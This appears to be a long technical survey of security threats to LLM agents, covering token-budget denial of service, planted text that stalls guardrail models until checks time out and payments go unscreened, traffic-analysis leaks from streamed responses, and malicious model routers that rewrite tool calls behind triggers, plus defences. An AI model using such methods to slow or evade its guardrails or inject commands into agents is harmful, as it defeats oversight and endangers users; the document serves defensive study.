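Chen and colleagues compared the system with an agent that had the same subtasks but no protection, using 127 tasks, most of them in customer service. Without an attack, both agents built on the model Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in 76% of tasks and used almost the same number of tokens. The table shows the same model's results under attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task at the highest level, unprotected | Protected | Effect of protection on success at that level | Protected success across all levels, with and without recovery |
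|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% to 43% | 58% and 21% |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower | 64% and 23% |
| False timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% to 48% | 55% and 31% |

With budgets but no recovery, the attacks cost little, but the agent failed at least two thirds of its tasks. Recovery roughly doubled or tripled the success rate and used less than 40% of its pool. But under the heaviest padding, the protected agent still finished fewer tasks than the agent without limits. The attacks used fixed text and at most four injections per task, so they don't show what an attacker could achieve by probing the recovery rules. The method also needs tasks that the host can plan in advance and verify, so it suits refunds better than open-ended research.

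### The guardrail as a target

Spending limits don't distinguish proper refunds from fraudulent ones, so many companies add a guardrail, a second model that reads the agent's proposed action and its context, then allows or blocks the action before the harness carries it out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a check like this that runs on every tool call and is on by default for most subscribers to the company's coding agent. The agent has to wait for each decision, so an attacker who can slow down the guardrail can delay the agent's work.

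Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from that of *Beyond Max Tokens*, did this in *From Shield to Target* by planting text in web pages, files and tool results. The guardrail read the planted text along with the rest of the agent's context. Because the text resembled the guardrail's own safety checklist, the guardrail wrote a much longer analysis before reaching a verdict.

The attack lengthened the reasoning of eight guardrail models to between 13 and 63 times normal. Six earlier denial-of-service methods reached at most 1.2 times on the one model used for comparison. In a test with a web shop, the average check time rose from 1.3 seconds to 35. The slowest check, in a system of several cooperating agents, took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as normal, though planted tool results in that system slowed checks about tenfold on average. When agents shared one guardrail,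 a single poisoned document made the other agents wait about two minutes and cut their throughput by 23%.

A filter trained to detect prompt injection rated the planted text as almost certainly harmless. Zhou, Wang and colleagues argue that a more capable guardrail would do worse because it would follow the false checklist more faithfully. Their results are mixed. In the web shop, checks took 27.6 times as long with GPT-4o mini, but 6.9 times with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoner.

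A more promising defence is to limit the guardrail's input. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that Anthropic deliberately withholds tool results from its classifier. This blocks the most direct route for planted text to reach the classifier, although an agent might still repeat that text in its own messages. In the multi-agent tests, some of the text still worked after other agents had rewritten it.

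### Failing open or closed

A time limit ends the longest checks, but it leaves the harness with a proposed action and no verdict. The system then either allows the action unscreened (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed).

Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested both in the web shop, with ten tasks and a limit of 30 seconds per check. Without an attack, the agent completed five tasks. Under attack, the version that failed open completed six, but in one of them it entered payment details and submitted the order after ten of its checks had timed out. The version that failed closed blocked 34 of 55 actions and completed three tasks. With so few tasks, the difference between five and six means little. The unscreened payment is more serious, because an attacker could stall the guardrail first and then attempt an action that it would normally block. Failing closed prevents this, but it allows the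 denial of service to succeed.

The harness can also hand the decision to a person. The Decoder reports that Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that a session starts in manual mode if automatic mode is unavailable. This works well when a developer is at the keyboard. An agent working overnight with nobody watching waits for approval, which amounts to failing closed.

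A system can also fail closed for some actions and keep others available. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes this for robots that a language model controls. If the check fails, the robot refuses ordinary commands but can still carry out a few pre-approved ones, such as stopping or asking for human help. The support agent could also keep acknowledging tickets and passing them to staff while refunds wait. An attacker could still delay the refunds, but customers would reach a person.

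### A budget for the support agent

Suppose the ticket about the double charge takes four model requests and 32,000 input tokens, with the same 5,000-token starting prompt and 2,000 tokens per turn as in the earlier examples. The company sets a budget of 150,000 input tokens, and the harness checks it before each request. If an attack draws the agent into a loop, the first ten requests use 140,000 tokens, and the harness refuses the eleventh because its 25,000 tokens would exceed the budget.

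Now suppose an attacker controls the server that looks up payments and adds 60,000 tokens of padding to its result. The first three requests take 5,000, 7,000 and 69,000 tokens. The fourth would take 71,000 and bring the total to 152,000, so the harness stops the task. By then the support agent has asked the billing agent for the refund but hasn't written to the customer. She may file another ticket, and a harness that restarts the task from the beginning may order a second refund. The attacker can repeat this with every ticket that needs a payment lookup, so none of those customers gets an answer, even though each ticket uses only 81,000 tokens.

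A 10,000-token limit on tool output would keep this ticket under 50,000 tokens, provided the harness kept the part of the result that contains the real payments. A shared daily budget is harder to protect. If the company allows 14 million tokens a day, it can handle 437 ordinary tickets, or 100 that each use 140,000 tokens. Someone who sends 100 of these larger tickets in the morning leaves the other customers without an agent until the next day. Giving each customer account its own allowance would limit the damage, but only if an attacker can't easily open a hundred accounts.

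## What an eavesdropper learns from encrypted agent traffic

An agent's operator may notice attacks on cost and availability because they change what the agent does. A passive eavesdropper only copies traffic. TLS can detect tampering, but it can't detect this copying because every packet arrives unaltered.

The eavesdropper might be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. They rely on traffic analysis, often helped by the address at the other end of the connection, and don't need a weakness in the encryption algorithms. Unlike the operator of a router, they never see the plaintext.

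### Why a streamed answer leaves a pattern

Message lengths stay visible under TLS because encryption barely changes them. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation for modern encryption schemes:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant

The length of one complete answer reveals fairly little. However, models generate text one token at a time, and most services stream it, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. This lets the user start reading at once, but it also lets an eavesdropper measure the length of each piece.

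Suppose a model writes "You were charged twice" as four tokens of 3, 5, 8 and 6 characters, counting the spaces. If the service adds a fixed 100 bytes to each token, the eavesdropper sees messages of 103, 105, 108 and 106 bytes and can subtract 100 from each to get the token lengths. Many phrases fit those four lengths, but far fewer fit a sequence of several hundred. McDonald and Bar Or describe a 2024 attack by Weiss and colleagues, who trained a language model to turn such sequences back into plausible sentences.

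An eavesdropper can also learn from the gaps between messages. Many servers use speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. As a result, predictable text arrives in bursts and less predictable text more slowly.

### Recognising a topic

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They used a language model to write 100 phrasings of a question on the topic and sent each phrasing 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added extra spaces to make each prompt unique, so that cached answers wouldn't distort the timing. They then recorded the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted messages and trained three kinds of classifier on them, holding back 20 of the 100 phrasings for the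 test.

A classifier like this gives each conversation a score, and the eavesdropper flags those above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic. Recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the eavesdropper flags. Lowering the threshold catches more on-topic conversations but usually adds false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes this trade-off by averaging precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would score about 50% here because nearly half of the test conversations were on the topic.

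McDonald and Bar Or report that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but their detailed results show 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%. Mistral Large's score rounded to 100%. Google's Gemini models scored between 82% and 84%, and Amazon's two Nova models scored 71% and 78%. Message sizes alone were usually enough, while timing alone gave much weaker results for most models.

Almost no real traffic is about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected their results to a mix with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at 5% to 20% recall, and for eight of them it was still 100% at 50% recall.

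A projection like this depends on the false-positive rate, the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags. For example, if an eavesdropper monitors 10 million unrelated conversations and 1,000 on the topic, a classifier with 20% recall would find 200 of the 1,000.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
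| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 200 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 200 | 95% |

Measuring a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 takes far more than 11,716 unrelated questions, and the test used only some of those. For several models, the projected precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. A single false alarm among 2,343 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total, would produce the 10.5% figure. The "100%" therefore seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a sample of about this size. A classifier with an actual false-alarm rate of one in 780 would have about a 5% chance of raising none in such a sample, and its precision at 20% recall would be below 2%. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the same research, describes the precision figures as projections limited by the amount and variety of the data.

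The test also had a narrow target, since the 100 phrasings are mostly versions of one question. Their answers probably resemble one another more than answers to varied questions about financial crime would. McDonald and Bar Or did not test a broader set. However, when they used 121,111 recorded conversations from GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, all of the attacker's classifiers kept improving as they added training data.

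### Recovering the text

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NETECHO*, tried to recover whole conversations, including the user's prompt. Their attacker first uses the same application as an ordinary customer, sends it thousands of prompts and records the text and traffic of each exchange. A matching model then looks for recorded conversations whose traffic patterns resemble the victim's. A local language model uses these as examples to write a likely response, and can choose only words whose lengths fit the victim's traffic.

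The prompt is harder to recover than the response because the streamed packets carry only the response. The attacker uses a reasoning model to generate several possible prompts from the examples and the reconstructed response, sends each one to the application, and checks which produces traffic most like the victim's. The best match is used as an example in the next round.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues report an average success rate of 95% on medical and legal conversations. They count an attempt as successful if the recovered text is at least 50% similar to the original, averaged over the prompt and response. That threshold is easy to meet with standardised documents. In the medical set, before any reconstruction, the examples that the matching model found scored 0.94 for similarity in meaning to the victim's prompts and 0.86 to the responses.

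A character-by-character comparison better measures how much text the attack recovered. The retrieved medical examples, which were old conversations about similar illnesses, scored 0.32 against the victim's responses. After three rounds of reconstruction, the scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.85, depending on how the application delivered its text. The scores for legal text ranged from 0.49 to 0.94. The best reconstructions came close to the original wording, while the worst medical one hardly improved on the retrieved examples. The attacker also needs to know the application and the kind of documents it handles. A colleague who uses the same internal tool may know this, but someone watching a whole city's traffic is less likely to.

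### What tool use reveals

A chat connects to one service, but an agent may also contact databases, websites and payment companies, and each connection can reveal something about the task. If the billing agent contacts a payment company shortly after the support agent exchanges messages with the model provider, an eavesdropper outside the company can guess that a customer is getting a refund.

Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied agents that run on the user's own machine and visit 70 to 140 web domains for each query. Their eavesdropper saw the timing and size of the traffic, along with the domain names, which appear in address lookups and in the opening messages of TLS connections. From this trace, a language model inferred prompts that captured over 73% of the original prompts' functional and domain knowledge,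 on a similarity measure that Jeong and colleagues devised. The attack remained effective when they hid 40% of the trace. It assumes that the user has neither a VPN (a service that carries all traffic through one encrypted tunnel) nor encrypted address lookups.

Running the model locally to keep prompts private may therefore expose the subject of the research through the websites the agent visits. With a hosted research agent, the hosting company's servers make those visits, so the user's internet provider doesn't see them. *ANT* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) describes a similar difference within one coding agent. When Claude Code searches the web, it passes the job to the model's servers, so an eavesdropper mostly sees traffic to the model. When it fetches a particular page, it looks up the address and downloads the page directly.

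Agents also reveal information through the size of their requests to the model. Because each request repeats the conversation so far, it is larger than the previous one by roughly the combined size of the model's last reply and the latest tool result. An eavesdropper could tell a short database record from a long log file without reading either.

An eavesdropper can detect tool use even from a user's encrypted connection to a hosted agent. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (October 2025), Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that image generation produced a little text, then a pause, then a large burst of traffic. A web search produced one burst for retrieval and another for the summary. Their classifier distinguished five kinds of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy and identified which of 50 agents a person was using with 86.7% accuracy.

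Zhang, Deng and colleagues then tried to infer users' occupations from the agents they used over time. For 3,306 simulated users in occupations with high exposure to language models, the correct occupational group was among the top three guesses, out of twelve possible groups, 73.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The figure fell to 58.9% when they included all 923 occupations. A test with 49 real people gave 69.1%, but it used their stated preferences for agents, so it is weaker evidence of what an eavesdropper could learn from intercepted traffic.

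*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) extends the question to teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including coding, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. The eavesdropper saw the agents' traffic with the model but not their messages to one another. A classifier correctly identified the kind of task about 86% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With traffic from only one agent, its accuracy was 66.5% when the agents all talked to each other directly and 78% when a central planner coordinated them.

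The size of agents' requests to the model was the most useful feature in both arrangements. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed every feature based on size, the classifier was still right 54% to 59% of the time, using the order and timing of the work. A classifier trained on one arrangement and tested on the other was right only 52% of the time, so an attacker would do best to train on examples from a team organised like the victim's.

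The benchmark also covers ordinary chat. From the responses alone, a classifier identified the type of request (out of six) 67% of the time and the model that answered (out of ten) about 96% of the time. These results may overstate what an attacker could learn, because Pouryousef and colleagues ran open models on their own server instead of measuring commercial services, and every recording belonged to a category the classifier already knew.

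Li and colleagues tested a wider range of agent behaviour and got weaker results. They recorded 3,114 runs across five scenarios, such as answering general questions and checking scientific claims. The best of 13 existing methods recognised the scenario 72.7% of the time. The best classifier for individual steps assigned them to the correct one of 47 groups of actions 46% of the time. Checking scientific claims and answering general questions were hard to tell apart, since both involve searching and then summarising. However, Li and colleagues masked the server addresses, which a real eavesdropper would often have.

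Companies could use the same techniques to look for misuse of their own agents, but the low base rate is a problem here too. Only 20 of the 209 test runs in this benchmark were malicious, so labelling every run harmless would have been about 90% accurate. All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate, but seven of them found fewer than half of the malicious runs. Several methods caught attacks on websites but missed the writing of malicious code, which looks like ordinary programming from outside. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) adds that traffic analysis needs trained models for each agent and provider, and doesn't show which user or program was responsible.

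### What the defences cost

Most defences either disguise the size of each message or reduce how many measurements the eavesdropper gets. McDonald and Bar Or tested three such defences on GPT-4o mini, which was highly vulnerable and unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Area under the curve, before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each message | 97.5% to 92.9% | A little more data |
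| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% to 94.8% | A short wait for each batch |
| Injected dummy packets | 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Even small reductions like these may matter a great deal when the topic is rare. In the original tests, Azure's version of GPT-4o mini scored 93.4%, close to the padded result, but its projected precision at 10,000 to 1 was only 2.3% at 10% recall. About 42 of every 43 flagged conversations would be false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or concluded that padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques.

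That conclusion is less secure if the eavesdropper can watch the same person repeatedly. Suppose one person in 10,000 discusses the topic in two conversations and nobody else discusses it. With the same classifier and independent errors, about 85% of the people flagged both times would have discussed the topic, but the eavesdropper would catch only 1% of those who did. The errors may not be independent, since a person with a harmless interest that resembles the topic could trigger a false alarm every time.

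Random padding doesn't change the timing of messages, and averaging over many messages can still reveal something about their original lengths. Padding every message to the same length is stronger. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024), a study of how speculative decoding exposes a user's query, constant-length padding reduced the attack's success rate to 2%, the same as random guessing. But every message must then be as large as the longest one the service might send. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) gives a more extreme example from general internet traffic, where padding a 40-byte packet to the usual maximum of 1,500 bytes makes it almost 38 times as large.

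Batching hides individual token lengths, but it delays text in proportion to the size of the batch. At 50 tokens a second, a batch of five adds at most a tenth of a second, while a batch of 55 makes the user wait more than a second for each piece of text. In simulation, batches of five tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models McDonald and Bar Or tested. In practice, the attack still scored 99% against Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which sent more than four tokens at a time. Against Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55, the attack's projected precision was below 1% at every level of recall.

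Dummy packets keep the stream fast. They reduced the score of size-based attacks from 90% to 72% for Grok 3 mini but made no useful difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

A non-streamed response removes the sequence, and Microsoft recommends it to users who are worried about privacy. It makes a person in a chat window wait for the whole answer, but an unattended agent loses much less because the harness needs a complete tool call before it can run anything. An eavesdropper can still see the total size and time. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work in which the total response time revealed the number of output tokens, which in turn revealed the language of a translation. If the support agent approves refunds in one line and explains refusals in three paragraphs, an eavesdropper may be able to tell which one the customer got.

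None of these measures hides an agent's other connections. Jeong and colleagues tried adding decoy research tasks and steering agents towards general-purpose websites or the model's own knowledge. The defences reduced the attack's effectiveness by 29% on average and had little effect on the quality of the agents' reports. Decoy tasks also use extra tokens and bandwidth, which a company would have to pay for.

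### Which providers fixed the leak

Cloudflare added random padding in March 2024 in response to the attack by Weiss and colleagues. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers of their own attack in June 2025 and published it in November. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for the models it hosts on Azure. Other providers declined or didn't respond. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already sent tokens in groups, probably to reduce the number of network messages rather than as a defence.

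OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random text to each streamed message, and Mistral adds a similar field. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, this padding is on by default, but developers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network. The padding applies to streamed responses, so it doesn't hide the growing size of an agent's requests.

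Microsoft tested Azure's fix and found that it reduced the attack to a level the company no longer considers a practical risk. The test measured whether an eavesdropper could recognize a chat's topic, which is easier to hide than an agent's sequence of tool calls. Pouryousef and colleagues didn't test any commercial provider's padding, so their 2026 benchmark doesn't show how well the fixes protect agents.

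In October 2025, Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that companies building their own applications on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often lose the protection that those providers' chat websites have. On the chat websites, an eavesdropper saw only large packets of several thousand bytes. A company's own server, however, receives the provider's padded or batched response, removes any padding and streams the text to the customer's browser one token at a time over a new TLS connection.

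Zhang, Wu and colleagues found this difference when they classified medical conversations into ten topics. They could identify the topic 73% of the time from direct GPT-4o API traffic, and 92% of the time from the traffic of a chatbot built on the same model with a common web framework. They knew of no provider except Cloudflare that padded its API traffic, so their GPT-4o recordings may predate OpenAI's fix. The fix wouldn't change the chatbot result, because the provider's padding doesn't carry over to the connection between the chatbot and the customer. If the company in the running example offers a chat window that streams the support agent's replies, it has to pad or batch those replies itself.

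## Model routers as men in the middle

A router's operator can read an agent's conversation with a model, and can change the model's replies before the agent acts on them, without breaking any encryption. An eavesdropper on the network, by comparison, has to infer the conversation from the size and timing of its packets.

### How a router splits the connection

Suppose the company with the support agent sends its model requests through a router. Each request then goes through these steps:

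1. The harness looks up the router's address in its settings, where a developer has also stored a key that the router's operator issued.
2. The harness opens a TLS connection to that address. The router presents a valid certificate for its own name.
3. The harness sends the whole conversation so far, and the router decrypts it. The router now holds the ticket, the customer's payment records and any password that a tool result happened to contain, all in plaintext.
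4. The router checks the company's key, chooses a provider and an account to bill, and swaps in the provider key for that account.
5. The router opens a second TLS connection, this time as the provider's client, and sends the request.
6. The provider's reply arrives over the second connection. The router decrypts it, records the number of tokens, encrypts it again for the first connection and sends it to the harness, which runs any tool call it contains.

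Each connection is secure on its own, but nothing ties the reply that left the router to the one that entered it.

In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 25 popular agents and chat programs for which a custom model address would make sense. They found that 23 accepted such an address or let users supply their own key.

Routers can also form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller buys from an aggregator, which uses OpenRouter, a large commercial router, to reach the model's host. Every company in the chain can read and change the conversation, but the developer configured only the first router and can't see the others.

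### When a chosen router becomes an attacker

A classic man-in-the-middle attack depends on concealment, but the company knows about its router, so a router that only forwards requests isn't attacking anyone. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still calls it a machine-in-the-middle "by design", because it can do everything an interceptor can. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) prefers the term "authorized mediation". According to Luo and colleagues, the user has agreed to let the router read messages in order to forward them, but not to let it alter what the agent executes.

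Whether a router counts as a man in the middle usually depends on what the customer has agreed to. The harness runs a tool call on the assumption that the model wrote it, and a router that rewrites the call exploits that assumption. Not every change is dishonest, since a router may convert between providers' formats or switch to a backup model that the customer has accepted. It is harder to judge a router that only reads the traffic, because the customer has agreed to some reading. A router that copies a cloud password out of a conversation and uses it has clearly gone beyond forwarding, while one that stores conversations may or may not be breaking its contract. Hidden routers further down a chain come closest to the classic man-in-the-middle attack.

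### Testing 428 routers

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested how often routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 paid routers through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify storefronts and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley's account of the full paper, they registered an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, on tasks that normally lead to shell commands, package installations and file changes. They executed every tool call the router returned and watched for unexpected network connections, files and processes. An analysis agent then reviewed the suspicious runs. They counted a router as injecting code only if it had rewritten a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or software package.

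They also seeded the traffic with credentials that nobody had a legitimate reason to use, including monitored keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS and the key to a small Ethereum wallet.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote tool calls to run malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only after a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
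| Drained the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two routers with triggers behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other altered replies only if the agent ran tool calls without asking for approval and the project was written in Rust or Go. A customer who tried either router with ten questions would have found nothing wrong. Other routers may have had triggers that the tests never set off, so nine is a minimum for this sample.

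The credential figures are less certain. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) points out that any router in a chain could have leaked a planted key, so the router under test may not have leaked it. The loss from the wallet was under $50.

The sample represents the resale market, where anonymous sellers offer cheap or otherwise unavailable access to models. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates dominated the free ones. Liu and colleagues didn't test enterprise gateways or well-known services such as OpenRouter, so the overall rate of 2.1% is weak evidence about them. The paid group is also too small to show whether paying affects the risk of getting a malicious router. Even if the 28 paid routers had been a random sample, finding one malicious router would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

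In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 routers from a different part of the market in November 2026. These routers had English interfaces, took credit cards or PayPal, and offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The researchers found no confirmed cases of injected code in 3,332 responses. If 2.1% of such routers injected code, a sample of 20 would contain no offenders about 65% of the time, so the two studies don't conflict. The test requests were also short and harmless, with no credentials to steal and no long sessions that might set off a trigger.

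Wu and colleagues did find other problems. In the first round, four routers returned tool calls even though the request had disabled them, but none did when retested 11 to 18 days later. Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests, and in at least one case the extra tokens appeared on the bill. If a router added 4,200 tokens to each of the four requests in the support agent's ordinary 32,000-token ticket, the company would pay for 48,800 tokens. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the routers had added hidden text or misreported the count.

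### What the decoys collected

Even a router run without malicious intent can expose its customers if it uses a stolen key or forwards traffic to a badly secured server. In one test of this, Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on forums and in chat groups that router operators use. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

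They then set up deliberately weak routers on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that these decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses, and that other people's routing chains later began to use them. The decoys processed about two billion tokens and received 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, with 99 different credentials visible in the traffic.

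In 401 of the 440 sessions (91%), the agent ran its tool calls without asking for approval. Anyone who controlled the decoys could have replaced a command in those sessions without the user having to approve it. The users had no way to know that the decoys were handling their requests. The sessions belonged to people whose requests had already reached a badly secured router, so the share may differ among Codex users in general.

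### How agents respond to altered replies

Liu and colleagues built a malicious router and sent 1,000 requests per attack type through each of four agent programs, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the programs checked whether a reply came from the model unaltered. All tool calls with rewritten commands arrived in a valid form, as did 99.6% of those with swapped packages. Crosley stresses that these figures measure only delivery, since a permission prompt or sandbox could still have stopped the commands.

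Fu and colleagues used 400 malicious samples to test whether Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode would act on the altered replies. The simplest method replaced the whole reply with a malicious tool call. Subtler methods added a call to the genuine reply, rewrote the explanation to match, or regenerated the reply so that its wording resembled the model's own. Without added protections, the agents stopped none of the attacks. Restricting the agent to approved commands and having a second model review the replies both helped, but only partly.

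Luo and colleagues tested a change that a reviewer could easily miss. When a model returned a correct bug fix, their router altered one edit to introduce a security flaw and left the rest of the program working. They ran this on 60 pairings of a model with a bug from Django, a widely used web framework. The altered patches failed a hidden security check in 69% of runs, compared with 10.5% without tampering, but still passed the project's public tests in 52% of runs. On a larger set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the flaw.

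The model's safety training doesn't prevent this, because the router changes the output after the model has finished. A developer who relies on passing tests may merge the flawed code, since tests check whether the program works and rarely cover this kind of weakness.

### Checks on the customer's side

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that customers can install without help from the provider. A policy gate blocks shell commands that download from unapproved domains or install unapproved packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call on signs such as risky command patterns. A log records requests and responses for later investigation but stops nothing. Crosley reports these results for the first two, all from artificial samples:

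| Defence | Rewritten commands | Swapped packages | Attacks behind a trigger | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |

The gate did well only against attackers who didn't know about it. In a second test, the attacker put the malicious code on an approved domain or planted a local script that a harmless-looking command later ran, and every sample got past the gate. Anomaly screening also weakened under realistic limits on false alarms. At its 6.7% false-alarm rate, a task with 200 harmless tool calls would produce about 13 false alarms. At a 1% rate, the screening caught 43.5% of the rewritten commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

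Both defences check whether a tool call looks acceptable, because they have no copy of the model's original reply to compare it with. For the support agent, a gate could require every refund to go to the card the customer paid with. This would stop a router's operator from sending the money to their own account, but not from ordering a refund for an accomplice who had made a real purchase and wasn't owed a refund, because that order would look like any other.

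The altered code in Luo and colleagues' experiments was even harder to detect. On the programming exercises, a filter for statistically unusual text caught 30% of the changes, and a prompt-injection detector caught 2%.

### Why certificate pinning doesn't help

A client that uses certificate pinning accepts only a particular certificate or key, even if a public certificate authority has signed another one. This protects the connection against an impostor who has obtained a false certificate in the router's name.

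Certificate pinning detects impostors, but the router is the server the harness intends to reach. If the harness pins the router's certificate, the router passes the check and can then rewrite the reply. If the harness pins the provider's certificate instead, the connection fails because the router doesn't have the provider's private key, so the company can't use a router at all. Mutual TLS doesn't prevent the rewriting either, because it only adds proof of the client's identity.

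### Responses signed by the provider

Liu and colleagues propose that the provider sign each tool call, so that the client can check who produced it and whether anyone has changed it. Email has a similar system, DKIM, that lets a recipient check a message after it has passed through several mail servers. Liu and colleagues knew of no major model provider that signed its tool calls.

Luo and colleagues built a working version called sign-c, with one program that signs replies on the provider's side and another that checks them beside the agent. A signature over the exact bytes of a reply would fail even with honest routers, which often reorder fields or change spacing. The signing program therefore reduces each reply to the parts that determine the agent's actions: the tool calls in order, with their identifiers, names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. It then signs

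b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here, s is the session, t the turn, q the request and c the part of the reply that the agent acts on. The function κ puts its input into a standard form, and H computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the input changes. The session and turn prevent a router from reusing an old refund order, and the hash of the request ties the reply to that request. The checking program recomputes these values and releases the tool call only if everything matches. It also signs outgoing requests so that the provider's side can detect if a router has altered them.

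A router might try to remove the signature and make it appear that the provider doesn't sign its tool calls. To prevent this, the checking program must already have a list of which providers sign and which keys they use, obtained from a source outside the router's control. The router can then only forward the tool call unchanged or cause a visible failure.

In tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and no genuine ones. It added about 3 milliseconds to model calls that typically took almost 18 seconds. The tests of genuine traffic covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not conversion between providers' formats, which is one of the main reasons to use a router. The signature also doesn't cover ordinary prose, so if the support agent's message to the customer is plain text and not a tool call, the router could still change a phone number in it.

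Signatures protect integrity but not secrets, because the router has already read the payment records and any credentials in the request before the provider can sign anything. Luo and colleagues include an optional layer that encrypts the conversation between their two programs, except for the fields needed for routing, such as the model's name. The 3 milliseconds include this encryption. The layer requires the provider's side to decrypt requests as well as sign replies. Luo and colleagues didn't evaluate how well it protects secrets.

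### A router inside a hardware enclave

Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS, a router that prevents its operator from reading the conversation and requires no changes by the provider. It uses a hardware enclave, an isolated part of a machine that even the administrator can't read or modify. The harness's TLS connection ends inside the enclave, where a second connection to the provider begins. The operator's ordinary software still checks customers' keys, chooses accounts and handles billing, but it receives only labels, credentials and usage figures.

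The enclave is only as trustworthy as the program inside it, so the client has to check that program before sending anything. The operator publishes the source code and records each release in a public log. The client reviews the code, builds it and computes a hash of the result. At the start of each session, a small program running beside the agent sends the enclave a random number. The hardware returns a signed statement containing that number, a hash of the program it is running and a hash of the enclave's TLS certificate. The client's program releases the conversation only if all three match the values it expects. This procedure, called remote attestation, identifies both the server and the code that will decrypt the conversation, whereas certificate pinning identifies only the server.

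The enclave forwards requests and replies without changing them and can send them only to destinations built into its code. In Xie and colleagues' tests, all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues defined succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS.

The trusted part of the router has 851 lines of code, few enough to review. On a broader count, it has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in the code to test whether coding agents could review it. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. Ten faults are a small test, and a malicious author would try harder to hide a flaw.

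AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same forwarding code takes 3.7 milliseconds when run as an ordinary program, so the enclave accounts for 2 milliseconds of the delay. The delay grows to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes, and opening a session takes another 12. An agent's later requests can approach one megabyte, as in the earlier hundred-turn example, where the last request has 203,000 tokens, or about 0.8 megabytes at four characters per token. Even so, the delay is short compared with a model call of a second or more.

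AEGIS assumes that the provider is honest, since the provider still reads everything, and that the reviewers understood the code correctly. It also assumes that the hardware and its signing keys are sound. Physical and side-channel attacks on the enclave are out of scope. Because AEGIS doesn't pin the provider's key, it relies on public certificate authorities not to issue anyone a false certificate in the provider's name.

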